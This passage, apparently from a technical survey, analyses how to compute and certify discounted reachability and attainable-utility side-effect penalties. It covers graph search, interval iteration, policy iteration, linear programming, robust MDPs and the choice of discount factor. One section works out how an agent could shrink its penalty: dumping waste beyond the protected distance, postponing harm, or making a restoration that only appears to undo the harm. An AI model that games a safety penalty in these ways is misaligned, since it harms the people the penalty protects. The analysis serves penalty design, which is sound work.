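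A graph search finds the lost states without this wait. It starts at the target and marks every state with an action that leads there, then every state with an action that leads to a marked state, and so on until it finds no new ones. The agent can't reach the target from any unmarked state, so the reachability there is exactly 0. A breadth-first search marks states in order of their distance to the target, so it also finds $d(x)$ for every marked state. The discount factor is needed only in the last step, to compute the reachability $\gamma^{d(x)}$.

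In a gridworld with 1,000 states and five actions, the search looks at 5,000 transitions per target, or 5 million for all targets. Interval iteration took 4.6 billion multiplications at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 46 billion at 0.999. With a million states, the search looks at $5 \times 10^{12}$ transitions, which takes about eight minutes at ten billion per second, compared with five days for interval iteration at 0.99 and 53 days at 0.999. (Fetching a transition from memory is often slower than a multiplication, so the real difference would be smaller.)

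A designer can store the distances and compute the penalty for several discount factors without searching again. The distances are also easy to check. A state at distance $d$ must have an action that leads to distance $d-1$ and none that leads to a distance below $d-1$, and a state at infinite distance must have only successors at infinite distance. If these conditions hold, the values $\gamma^{d(x)}$ solve the Bellman equation exactly, so they form a certificate of width 0.

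When transitions are random, the same search, if it follows every transition with positive probability, still finds every state from which the agent has no chance of reaching the target. It no longer gives the other values, because they depend on the transition probabilities.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each step takes the agent to the target with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it where it is. Its reachability $v$ satisfies $v = \gamma\,(p + (1-p)v)$, so

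$$v = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

If two estimates of $v$ differ by $w$, they differ by $\gamma(1-p)w$ after one more round. The error shrinks by the factor $\gamma(1-p)$, and bounds that start at 0 and 1 are within $\varepsilon$ of each other once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)+\ln(1/(1-p))} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)+p}.$$

The approximation holds when $1-\gamma$ and $p$ are both small. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the mean wait for a success is $1/p$, so whichever is shorter contributes the larger term in the denominator and largely determines the count. For a width of 0.01, the exact formula gives:

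| Chance per step | Mean wait in steps | Rounds at 0.99 | Rounds at 0.999 | Rounds at 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 230 | 417 | 454 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 417 | 2,302 | 4,185 |
| 0 | never succeeds | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 |

When the chance $p$ is 1% per step, raising the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only 37 rounds, although the number of rounds guaranteed to be enough grows tenfold. The program doesn't need to be given $p$ to save these rounds, because it can stop as soon as its bounds are close enough.

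The shorter delay doesn't always determine how many rounds are needed if the agent can postpone a risky attempt. In the earlier example with two rooms, trying the exit quickly leads to an outcome, but it still takes about 70 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 690 at 0.999 before the upper bound ranks the exit above walking between the rooms.

Starting from a tighter upper bound avoids most of these rounds. Discounting never raises a reachability value, so any sound upper bound on the undiscounted value is also an upper bound on the discounted one. Merging the two rooms and then running interval iteration without discounting gives a bound close to one half. If the discounted calculation starts from one half, the exit looks better from the second round on, and the upper and lower bounds are within 0.01 of each other after five rounds at either discount factor.

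### When the states mix

Auxiliary values can also converge faster than $\gamma$, because the errors in different states tend to become equal. Consider a machine that is either working or broken and changes its condition with probability 0.1 at each step. It earns a reward of 1 per step while it works, and nobody has any choices to make. If the errors in the two estimates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, one round turns them into

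$$\gamma(0.9\,e_1+0.1\,e_2) \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma(0.1\,e_1+0.9\,e_2).$$

Each round multiplies the difference between the two states' errors by $0.8\gamma$, but multiplies any error they share by only $\gamma$. The MacQueen–Porteus bounds remove the shared error, so their width also shrinks by a factor of $0.8\gamma$ per round. Starting from 0, these bounds come within 0.01 of each other after 41 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 53 at $\gamma = 0.999$. The simple bounds on auxiliary values take 917 and 11,508 rounds.

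Mustafin and colleagues extend this to models with choices. They assume that there is only one optimal policy. Under it, the world must have a single set of states that the agent keeps returning to from any starting point, and must not visit them in a fixed cycle. In a model with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, the span of the error, meaning its largest value minus its smallest, then shrinks over $|\mathcal{S}|^2$ rounds by at least

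$$\gamma^{|\mathcal{S}|^2}\,\iota,$$

where $\iota$ is a number below 1 that depends on the model. The average factor per round is $\iota^{1/|\mathcal{S}|^2}\gamma$, which is less than $\gamma$. After enough rounds, every state's error is an average of the initial errors in which the states that the agent keeps returning to have some weight. The part of the average that all states share cancels when one takes the span.

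The paper illustrates this with nine states in three groups called heaven, purgatory and hell, where the agent earns 1, 0 and −1 per step. The agent sometimes slips from heaven into purgatory and from purgatory into hell, but it can always get back. At discount factors from 0.8 to 0.999, the span kept shrinking by a roughly constant factor well below 1, even as $\gamma$ approached 1. A random model with ten states behaved the same way.

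Models of side effects often violate these assumptions. A box in the corner stays there, while elsewhere the agent can go on earning a reward, so the model has two separate sets of states where the agent can stay forever. Gridworlds also tend to have many equally short routes, and so many optimal policies. Mustafin and colleagues leave the case of separate regions with different long-run rewards to future work.

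Even where the theorem applies, its rate is hard to use in a proof. An earlier version, by Mustafin, Olshevsky and Paschalidis (2024), in *On Value Iteration Convergence in Connected MDPs*, gives an explicit factor of

$$\tau = 1-|\mathcal{S}|\,(\delta')^N$$

for every $N$ rounds, where $N$ can be as large as $|\mathcal{S}|^2 - 2|\mathcal{S}| + 2$. The number $\delta'$ is the product of $1-\gamma$, the smallest positive transition probability under the optimal policy, and the smallest amount by which an optimal action beats another, as a share of the range of rewards. Someone who wants to use the formula therefore has to know a good deal about the solution beforehand. With ten states, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.1 for each of the other two quantities, $\delta'$ is 0.0001 and $N$ can be 82. The factor $\tau$ is then $1 - 10^{-327}$, which saves nothing.

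A program can't stop after 53 rounds just because someone expects fast convergence. For the machine, one can verify the factor $0.8\gamma$ from the transition probabilities. In most models, verifying the result is easier, using the span stopping rule or a certificate. According to the 2024 paper, the span rule doesn't use $\tau$ or $N$, so the program stops sooner when convergence is fast, even if the rate is unknown.

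### Anchored value iteration

Another way to speed up value iteration is to change the update. Lee and Ryu (2023), in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, average each update with the starting estimate $U^0$:

$$U^k = \beta_k U^0 + (1-\beta_k)\,TU^{k-1}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{1}{1+\gamma^{-2}+\dots+\gamma^{-2k}}.$$

The weight $\beta_k$ of the starting estimate, the anchor, falls from round to round. Suppose that no value falls in the first update, as is the case when the estimates start at 0 and rewards are never negative, and that the initial error is at most 1. The residual after $k$ rounds is then at most

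$$\frac{(\gamma^{-1}-\gamma)(1+\gamma-\gamma^{k+1})}{\gamma^{-(k+1)}-\gamma^{k+1}},$$

which is about $1/(k+1)$ as long as $k$ is well below the effective horizon. Lee and Ryu also construct a model in which news of a reward has to travel along a chain of states. There, no method that only adds and subtracts multiples of earlier estimates and changes can guarantee a residual less than a quarter of this bound.

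At $\gamma = 0.999$, anchoring guarantees a residual of 0.001 after about 1,300 rounds, while ordinary value iteration from 0 needs about 6,900. But the error bound on the values is this residual divided by $1-\gamma$, which is 1. That is too loose to be useful for a reachability, which always lies between 0 and 1.

More rounds don't change the picture. Writing $g$ for $\gamma^{k+1}$ and dividing the bound above by $1-\gamma$ gives

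$$\text{error} \le \frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\gamma-g)\,g}{1-g^2},$$

which is about $4\gamma^{k+1}$ for large $k$. Ordinary value iteration guarantees an error of at most $\gamma^k$. Anchoring therefore needs about 5,990 rounds to guarantee an error of 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.999$, more than the 4,603 that the ordinary method needs. Lee and Ryu state plainly that their method improves the residual and not the distance to the solution.

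*Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) uses anchoring for about one effective horizon, then switches to ordinary updates. Its bound on the residual is within a constant factor of the best possible from any starting estimate. Dividing that bound by $1-\gamma$ gives about $22\gamma^t$ times the initial error after $t$ rounds, so the method doesn't shorten a proof about the values either.

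Their warm start is more useful for auxiliary values. It runs $t$ rounds without discounting, starting from 0, and divides the result by $t(1-\gamma)$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $t$ up to one effective horizon, the error is then at most

$$\frac{2M}{t(1-\gamma)}.$$

If $t$ is a full effective horizon, this is $2M$, whereas an estimate of 0 can be off by $1/(1-\gamma)$. $M$ measures how much the starting state matters beyond its effect on the long-run average reward. It also depends on the gain-dropping time, which is the longest expected time any policy can spend on actions that lower the best average still within reach. Such actions, like the push into the corner, cause irreversible losses.

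This works well in the four-state box world. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step the box spends on the left, and $\gamma = 0.999$. After 1,000 undiscounted rounds, the estimates for left, middle, right and corner are 1,000, 999, 998 and 0. Here $t(1-\gamma)$ is 1, so the division changes nothing. The true values are 1,000, 999, 998.001 and 0. One discounted round corrects the third estimate, and another changes nothing, which proves that all four are exact. The calculation takes 1,002 rounds instead of 11,508. The corner kept the span rule from stopping early, but it causes no delay here because the undiscounted rounds find the right long-run average for each part of the model.

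The theorem guarantees much less, only an error of at most 10 after the warm start, because $M$ is at most 5 in this example. As with the faster rates, a designer would have to prove a bound on $M$ to rely on this guarantee, but could check the final estimates without knowing $M$. Zurek and Chen explain that the known worst-case bound for methods of this kind uses models that become more complex as $t$ grows, so it does not rule out faster progress in a model with a small $M$.

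### Policy iteration and linear programming

Value iteration is slow to find the value of a lost option because each round only multiplies the wrong value by $\gamma$. Solving the value equation directly gives the answer at once. For a box stuck in the corner and a target elsewhere, the equation is $v = \gamma v$, and its only solution is 0.

Policy iteration starts with any policy, solves a system of linear equations for that policy's exact values, and then switches each state to the action that looks best given those values. It repeats these steps until no state switches. In Howard's version, all states switch at the same time. Suppose the target in the box world is "left" and the first policy never moves the box. At any discount factor, the first round switches "middle" to moving left, the second switches "right", and the algorithm stops after the third because no state switches.

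For discounted reachability in a deterministic world, Howard's method needs at most one more round than the longest finite distance to the target. If $v$ holds the values of the current policy, then $Tv \ge v$, and the next policy's values are at least $Tv$, so each round improves the values at least as much as a round of value iteration would. The value of a state $d$ steps from the target is therefore exact after at most $d$ rounds of switching.

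However, each round takes a lot of computation. Solving 1,000 equations by ordinary elimination takes about 330 million multiplications, about as many as 67,000 rounds of value iteration require in the sparse gridworld. Methods that exploit the many zeros in the equations can reduce that number considerably.

Linear programming, which optimizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, finds all the values in one calculation. The program looks for the smallest function $U$ that satisfies

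$$U(x) \ge r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_z p(z\mid x,a)\,U(z)$$

for every state and action. This is the condition $TU \le U$ for an upper certificate, so the solution is the tightest upper certificate there is. For reachability, one fixes the target's value at 1 and sets the rewards to 0.

Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, compare the running times that theorists have proved for finding exact solutions. The bound for Howard's method grows in proportion to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. For methods based on linear programming, the bound grows only with the logarithm:

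| $\gamma$ | Factor for Howard's method | Factor for linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 460 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 6,900 | 6.9 |
| 0.999999 | 14 million | 14 |

Graur and colleagues turn an approximate solver into an exact one by using approximate values to prove that certain actions can't belong to any optimal policy. Their algorithm discards those actions and solves the smaller model again, repeating until only optimal actions remain. In the deterministic version, each solve may rule out only one action. Choosing the policy at random rules out more actions per solve on average, so the number of solves grows with the number of states instead of the number of state-action pairs, apart from logarithmic factors.

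A penalty needs only approximate values, and for these linear programming pays off late in a sparse world. One of the solvers that Graur and colleagues cite takes time proportional to

$$\big(|\mathcal{S}|A+|\mathcal{S}|^{2.5}\big)\,\ln\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon},$$

where $A$ is the number of state-action pairs. For one target in the 1,000-state gridworld and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 500 million operations at $\gamma = 0.9999$, roughly the same as interval iteration. At 0.999, interval iteration needs about a tenth as many as the solver, and at 0.99999 it needs about eight times as many. This comparison leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, which could move the break-even point a long way.

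### Discount factors extremely close to 1

Computer scientists often treat the discount factor as part of the input and measure how the running time grows with the number of digits needed to write it. Writing $\gamma = 1-10^{-k}$ takes about $k$ digits, but the number of iterations guaranteed to be enough for value iteration grows like $10^k$, so value iteration is exponentially slow by this standard.

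It was long unknown whether Howard's method takes a polynomial number of iterations on deterministic models. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) constructs models with about $1.5n^2$ transitions on which the method takes about $n^2/2$ iterations, which is consistent with a conjecture that the number of iterations never exceeds the number of transitions. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, then proved that the number of iterations can grow exponentially with the number of states, even with at most two actions per state. A similar construction for long-run average rewards, with at most four actions per state, disproves the conjecture.

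Their models work like a binary counter. A policy's choices in certain states represent the digits of a number, and the rewards make the algorithm repeatedly add 1 to it. A counter with $b$ digits takes the algorithm through about $2^b$ policies. The main construction uses $118b+9$ states, so a 30-digit counter needs 3,549 states and takes about a billion iterations.

The discount factor in these models is

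$$\gamma = 1-\frac{1}{4^N r_{\max}},$$

where $N$ is the number of states and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward before a final shift that makes all rewards nonnegative. For the 30-digit counter, the effective horizon is more than $10^{2100}$ steps. Even the smallest model in the family, with 363 states, has one of more than $10^{218}$. No designer would choose such a discount factor for a penalty. At a fixed $\gamma$ such as 0.999, the older bounds on Howard's method still apply and rule out exponential growth.

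Dantzig's rule avoids the problem in deterministic models. It switches the action in only one state per iteration, where the switch gives the largest improvement, and then recalculates all the values. Post and Ye proved earlier that this rule is strongly polynomial: the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, regardless of $\gamma$ and the rewards. Zhong and Ye describe the difference between this rule and Howard's method as a "price" of algorithmic anarchy. Howard's method switches every state to the action that looks best under the current values, even though the other states' switches are about to change those values.

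Attainable utility preservation uses arbitrary auxiliary rewards, so the best plan may be to go around a cycle forever. Breadth-first search can't solve such problems, but Dantzig's rule solves them in a number of operations that doesn't depend on $\gamma$.

In models with chance, Howard's method can also take exponentially many iterations when $\gamma$ is part of the input. Linear programming solves these models in polynomial time. Graur and colleagues list among earlier results a 2005 method by Ye whose number of operations doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities and rewards have. Its bound still grows with the logarithm of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it isn't strongly polynomial when $\gamma$ is part of the input. A strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programs would remove this dependence. Graur and colleagues list finding one as an open problem, but Kalai (2026) reports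 in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI published one on November 24, 2026. Since a Markov decision process can be written as a linear program of about the same size, the result also covers discounted models with chance, whatever the discount factor. It limits how fast the number of operations can grow, but doesn't by itself make existing solvers faster.

On the same day OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about how many edges one must follow between two corners of a many-dimensional solid. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial guarantee for simplex methods that only move from corner to corner. Dantzig's rule is such a method, but the disproof does not affect its use here. In the linear program for a discounted decision process, corners correspond to policies and each edge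 changes the action in one state. Any policy is therefore at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ edges away from an optimal one, though finding a short route is difficult.

### Models with uncertain probabilities

A robust Markov decision process specifies a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action instead of a single distribution. The agent's value is the best it can guarantee against the worst probabilities in these sets. This is a direct way to handle an estimated model when computing a penalty. The robust value is a sound lower bound on a reachability, and letting the agent choose the most favorable probabilities as well as its actions gives the upper bound.

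The earlier model gives a box in the corner a 0.005 chance per step of returning to the middle. If the total error in each distribution may be up to 0.01, and the box can only stay or return to the middle, the true chance lies between 0 and 0.01. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the reachability of "middle" is then between 0 and 0.91, and the penalty for the corner push is between 0.07 and 0.75. The bounds are sound but wide because the data leave this much uncertainty. Where the designer knows the transitions exactly, the sets contain only one distribution and don't widen the bounds.

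Taking the worst case over a set doesn't increase the difference between two estimates, so the robust Bellman operator is still a contraction with factor $\gamma$. The bound on the number of rounds stays the same, but each round requires finding the worst distribution for every state and action. When the set limits the total absolute difference to $\delta$, the worst distribution is found by moving $\delta/2$ of probability from the best next states to the worst one.

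Three papers from 2026 prove that some robust models can be solved exactly in strongly polynomial time when the discount factor $\gamma$ is fixed. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves this for sets that limit the error in each individual probability, and *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves it for sets that limit the total error. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, improve both bounds and extend them to sets with separate lower and upper limits on each probability, sets that limit a weighted total error, and Wasserstein sets, which measure error by how far probability has to move. A designer can therefore allow larger errors for rarely observed transitions and keep a strongly polynomial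 guarantee at fixed $\gamma$.

The problem is harder when $\gamma$ is part of the input. Suilen and Pérez (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that solving robust models is then at least as hard as solving parity games, a kind of two-player game on a graph for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known when they wrote. One now exists, because the OpenAI results that Kalai reports include a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, and standard translations turn parity games into games of this kind.

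If each uncertainty set has few enough corners to list, the robust model is itself such a game, in which an opponent picks a corner after each action. The new algorithm then applies to it too, because discounting can be written as a chance of stopping. But some sets, such as those with separate limits on each probability, can have exponentially many corners, which is too many to list. Covering these sets for every discount factor requires a further argument.

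### What a better algorithm leaves unchanged

Value iteration can take thousands of rounds to bring a lost option's upper bound down to 0, and its count for auxiliary values includes an extra logarithm. Linear programming and exact policy evaluation avoid both problems because they don't work by shrinking the error by a factor of $\gamma$ each round. A long wait for a rare success isn't an obstacle for them either, because they solve for the value without simulating the delay.

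An exact solver is only as accurate as its model, so with the wrong box model it would return the same wrong penalty as value iteration. Precision also depends partly on the problem. When a program solves a policy's equations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, small errors in the input can grow by a factor of about $2/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 1-10^{-6}$, the result can lose about six of its 16 digits. Breadth-first search avoids this loss because it works with whole numbers of steps, but it requires a deterministic world.

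Large models also still require a lot of computation. With a million states, relative reachability needs a trillion values, which means a trillion operations even if each value takes only one. To prove that a one-step delay has a positive penalty, a designer still has to detect a small difference between two reachabilities, and no algorithm makes that difference larger.

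## Choosing the discount factor for a penalty that must be certified

A designer can calculate the discount factor from three requirements. The protected distance $d$ is the number of steps within which the loss of an option must be detectable. The least signal $\theta$ is the minimum drop in reachability that a permanent loss at that distance must cause. The width $\varepsilon$ is the maximum allowed gap between the proven bounds on each reachability value.

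If every move succeeds, losing an option $d$ steps away lowers its reachability by $\gamma^d$. Setting this equal to $\theta$ gives

$$\gamma = \theta^{1/d}.$$

Value iteration from both sides guarantees the width after $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\ln(1/\gamma)$ rounds. Since $\ln(1/\gamma) = \ln(1/\theta)/d$, this becomes

$$n = d\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\theta)}.$$

For a given signal and width, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the protected distance. For the storeroom 500 steps away and a width of 0.01, a signal of 0.5 requires $\gamma \approx 0.9986$ and 3,322 rounds, while a signal of 0.1 requires $\gamma \approx 0.9954$ and 1,000 rounds.

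Unscaled auxiliary values start with bounds $1/(1-\gamma)$ apart, so the count is

$$n = d\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln\big(1/(1-\gamma)\big)}{\ln(1/\theta)},$$

or 8,070 rounds for a signal of 0.5 and 2,169 for 0.1. Here the cost grows slightly faster than the distance, because $1-\gamma$ is roughly $\ln(1/\theta)/d$. Much of that precision may be unnecessary. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in the storeroom, losing it costs $\theta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 361 at $\theta = 0.5$. A width of 7 would be about as precise in relative terms as 0.01 is for reachability, and it takes about 3,300 rounds again.

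Detecting a loss takes less work than measuring it. Proving at least half of the loss takes $d + \ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ rounds, which is the distance plus one half-life. The table gives both counts for $d = 500$. Its last column shows how many adjacent options an action would have to move one step farther away to incur the same penalty as the loss.

| Signal $\theta$ | $\gamma$ | Rounds for a width of 0.01 | Rounds to prove half the loss | Equivalent one-step delays |
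|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9998 | 21,855 | 3,790 | about 4,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.9986 | 3,322 | 1,000 | about 360 |
| 0.1 | 0.9954 | 1,000 | 651 | about 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.9908 | 500 | 576 | about 1 |

Detection takes only 507 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes a low discount factor look efficient. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for a fixed policy, the discounted value of arriving safely is positive in the same states as the undiscounted value. So in principle, any discount factor above 0 can reveal a loss.

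In practice, a loss of $10^{-23}$ is far too small to change what the agent does, and rounding may remove it entirely. Double precision can store $10^{-23}$, but adding it to a total of 0.1 leaves the total unchanged, as does adding anything below about $10^{-17}$. A loss 500 steps away changes that total only if $\gamma$ is at least about 0.925.

These counts matter mainly in worlds with chance. In a deterministic world, graph search gives exact reachabilities for any discount factor, so the designer can choose $\theta$ without considering how much work certification takes. When the transition probabilities are estimated, model error also limits how small a width is useful. Keeping that error below 0.01 requires the total error in each transition distribution to be below about 0.00003 at $\theta = 0.5$ and 0.00009 at $\theta = 0.1$.

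### How strong the signal has to be

The signal has to be strong enough to outweigh whatever the agent gains by causing the loss. Suppose a harmful shortcut earns $g$ more task reward than the safe route and permanently cuts off a fraction $f$ of all states, none more than $d$ steps away. If the penalty applies once, relative reachability adds at least $\beta f\theta$ to the cost of the shortcut. The agent is then sure to prefer the safe route if

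$$\theta > \frac{g}{\beta f}.$$

With $g = 2$, $\beta = 100$ and a storeroom that accounts for 5% of the states, $\theta$ must exceed 0.4, which means a discount factor of about 0.9982. If the shortcut cuts off only one state in 1,000, the formula requires $\theta > 20$. No discount factor gives a $\theta$ that large, so the designer would have to raise $\beta$ or average over fewer states.

Raising $\beta$ has a limit too, because most tasks make some options harder to reach. Suppose the safe route earns $G$ and has an unavoidable penalty of $\beta P$. The agent gives up on the task once $\beta P$ exceeds $G$. A weight that makes the agent do the task safely therefore exists only if

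$$\frac{f\theta}{P} > \frac{g}{G}.$$

This condition does not depend on the weight $\beta$. If the task is worth 50 points and the shortcut adds 2, the harm must increase the unavoidable penalty by at least 4%. When $P$ consists of small delays, a higher discount factor helps by raising $\theta$ and usually lowering $P$. A larger $\beta$ can't make up for a discount factor that is too low, because it magnifies the delays as much as the loss.

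In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest $\beta$ that still let the agent complete its task. Attainable utility preservation has a similar upper limit on $\lambda$. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to 0. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore 1, so the agent never finishes if $\lambda > 1$, while a small $\lambda$ allows side effects again.

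That ceiling can make the penalty for losing a distant auxiliary reward very small. Suppose 29 auxiliary rewards pay 1 per step where the agent stands and one more pays 1 per step only in the storeroom. At $\theta = 0.5$, losing the storeroom gives a scaled penalty of $0.5/29.5$, or about 0.017. With $\lambda$ at most 1, the agent would accept that loss for any task gain above 0.017. A designer who wants to protect distant places should therefore include several auxiliary rewards that depend on them.

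The width also reduces the signal. If each reachability has a width of 0.01, the proven loss may be 0.02 below the true one. A signal of 0.5 may then fall to 0.48, which matters little, but a signal of 0.1 may fall to 0.08, which may require a $\beta$ 25% higher. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proves a similar condition for more general penalties. If no action gains more than $B$ in utility over the baseline action and every harmful action has a penalty of at least $\kappa$, a weight of $B/\kappa$ is enough to rule out harm. Errors in the scores behind the penalty lower $\kappa$ by at most twice their total size.

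Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, because people value some states more than others. A designer could use such weights to keep $\gamma$ low, but a weight that offsets the discounting is right for only one starting point. Suppose the storeroom's term is multiplied by $1/\gamma^{500}$ so that losing it counts as 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, bounding the weighted reachability to within 0.01 takes $d + \ln(1/\varepsilon)/\ln(1/\gamma)$ rounds, which is only 544. After the agent has walked 50 steps towards the storeroom, however, losing it counts as 194. At $\gamma = 0.9986$ and without weights, the same walk raises the signal from 0.50 to 0.54.

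### When the protected distance is unknown

The designer may not know how far away the important options are. If the designer assumes a distance of $d$ but the true distance is $d'$, the signal is $\theta^{d'/d}$. With $\theta = 0.5$ and a design distance of 500, a loss 1,000 steps away has a signal of 0.25, and one 2,000 steps away has 0.06. Underestimating the distance weakens the signal exponentially, while overestimating it increases the number of rounds only proportionally. A high guess is therefore safer, and the longest finite distance in the model is a natural upper limit.

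When transitions are random, the mean arrival time $m$ can replace the distance $d$. Discounted reachability is at least $\gamma^m R_1$, so setting $d = m$ guarantees a signal of at least $\theta R_1$ if the option is lost. For the ladder with ten rungs, $m$ is 2,046. Guaranteeing a signal of 0.5 then requires $\gamma \approx 0.99966$ and 13,594 rounds, and the actual signal is 0.59.

The breakdown reading of discounting also suits a designer who doesn't know how long people can wait, if $1-\gamma$ is the chance at each step that they run out of time. The waiting time then has a geometric distribution, which has the highest entropy among discrete distributions with a given mean, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the mean. The distribution is also memoryless, so the best action doesn't depend on how much time has passed. Turner and colleagues' 2022 paper uses the same distribution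 for the time until a human corrects the agent. In one form of their solution, the penalty for lost value has weight $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a correction at each step. If the designers expect to correct the agent after 100 steps, the weight is about 0.01.

### Many small delays and distant harm

At $\theta = 0.5$, a plan that moves 400 adjacent options one step farther away gets a larger penalty than one that closes the storeroom for good. Raising $\theta$ to 0.9 lets a plan move about 4,300 options before this happens, but takes 6.6 times as many rounds. That limit may still be too low in a model with a million states. Every discount factor below 1 has such a limit, and removing it requires counting permanent losses separately from delays.

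An agent can also reduce its penalty by doing harm far away. At $\gamma = 0.9986$, ruining a site 100 steps away counts as 0.87, and ruining one 2,000 steps away counts as 0.06. An agent that has to dump waste somewhere therefore has a reason to take it beyond the protected distance. Slow-acting harm is also penalized less when the penalty uses discounted inaction rollouts, so the protected distance has to include the delay before the harm takes effect.

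With the stepwise baseline, retreating from an option before destroying it doesn't by itself reduce the agent's total penalty. Moving $k$ steps away incurs a penalty of $\gamma^d(1-\gamma^k)$, and destroying the option from there adds $\gamma^{d+k}$. These sum to $\gamma^d$, the penalty for destroying it on the spot. But if the task takes the agent far away anyway, it incurs the penalty for moving whether or not it destroys the option, and destroying it then adds little. An agent that discounts its own future penalties also gains by postponing the harm.

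### Recoveries that come too late

Under reachability, an option counts as preserved if the agent can get it back, but getting it back may not help the people affected. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify the actions of AI agents that use software tools by whether the agent can undo them. They point out that an action can cause serious harm or waste people's time before anyone compensates for it.

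They count an action as exactly reversible only if the earlier state was completely recorded, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A penalty over states captures the last condition only if the states record who has seen what. Otherwise, deleting a public message appears to restore the original state, even though people have already read it. In one of their experiments, restoring a saved file recovered the original contents but erased a colleague's later edits. In a model that leaves out the colleague, the restoration would count as a full recovery, and a checker would certify it.

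Discounted reachability accounts for the time a recovery takes but not for its other drawbacks. Krakovna and colleagues note that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step has a large negative reward.

A high discount factor makes slow recoveries look better than they are. Suppose a fire extinguisher moves from 1 step away to 100. At $\gamma = 0.9986$ the loss is only 0.13, although the extinguisher is now useless in a fire. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the loss is 0.90, but the storeroom then has almost no weight, so one discount factor can't handle both the extinguisher and the storeroom.

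### Deadlines instead of discounting

A designer can also replace discounting with a deadline and use step-bounded reachability $R_{\le H}(x;y)$, the best probability of arriving within $H$ steps. To compute it, start with 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, then repeat

$$R_{\le k}(x;y) = \max_a \sum_z p(z\mid x,a)\,R_{\le k-1}(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \ne y,$$

keeping the target at 1. After exactly $H$ rounds the result is exact, apart from rounding, so there is no gap between bounds to close. With a deadline of 500 steps, this takes 500 rounds instead of 3,322, and in a deterministic world the loss of the storeroom counts as a full 1. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) makes a similar point about robot control. With a bounded horizon the method doesn't need a discount factor to converge, although one can still help by rewarding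 earlier arrival.

Every intermediate round gives the exact answer for a shorter deadline, so with one run per target, the designer can use a deadline of 10 steps for the fire extinguisher and 500 for the storeroom.

Deadlines are harder to check, however, because the values depend on how many steps remain. A deadline certificate therefore needs a separate set of values for every round, whereas a discounted certificate needs only one set per bound. For 1,000 states and 1,000 targets, 500 sets take about 4 gigabytes, while the two discounted bounds take 16 megabytes. The checker could also repeat the whole computation.

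There is no general shortcut for very long deadlines. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that deciding whether an action is the best first move is EXPTIME-complete when the input gives the horizon in binary. The running time of any algorithm must therefore grow exponentially with the size of the input in the worst case. Discounted models avoid this because linear programming solves them in polynomial time, even when $\gamma$ is extremely close to 1. The result makes no practical difference for a deadline of 500 steps.

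Capping the arrival time avoids the penalty's sudden jump at the deadline. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) scores plans by the expected time to reach a goal, and counts a failure as taking the whole episode. In its example, a path across ice takes 10 time steps, but the agent has a 50% chance of falling through and being stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The expected time is 30 steps, so a safe detour of 20 steps is better. Discounting would favor the detour only for $\gamma$ above about 0.933.

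They estimate these times with a neural network, which gives no proven bounds, but in an explicit model $H$ rounds are enough to compute the best expected time with a cap of $H$. The penalty for losing an option $d$ steps away would be $H-d$, and the penalty for a delay of $k$ steps would be $k$ as long as the option stays within the cap. Dividing the penalty for a lost option by $H$ gives a signal of $1-d/H$. A signal of 0.5 at 500 steps requires a cap of 1,000 steps, and therefore 1,000 rounds of computation.

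The measure has to depend on direction. Chowdhury and colleagues show that if falling through the ice takes one step, a symmetric measure can add at most one step to the fallen agent's measured time to the goal, even though the agent will never get there. Reachability and capped arrival time avoid this mistake because they measure from the current state to the option.

### Separating permanent loss from delay

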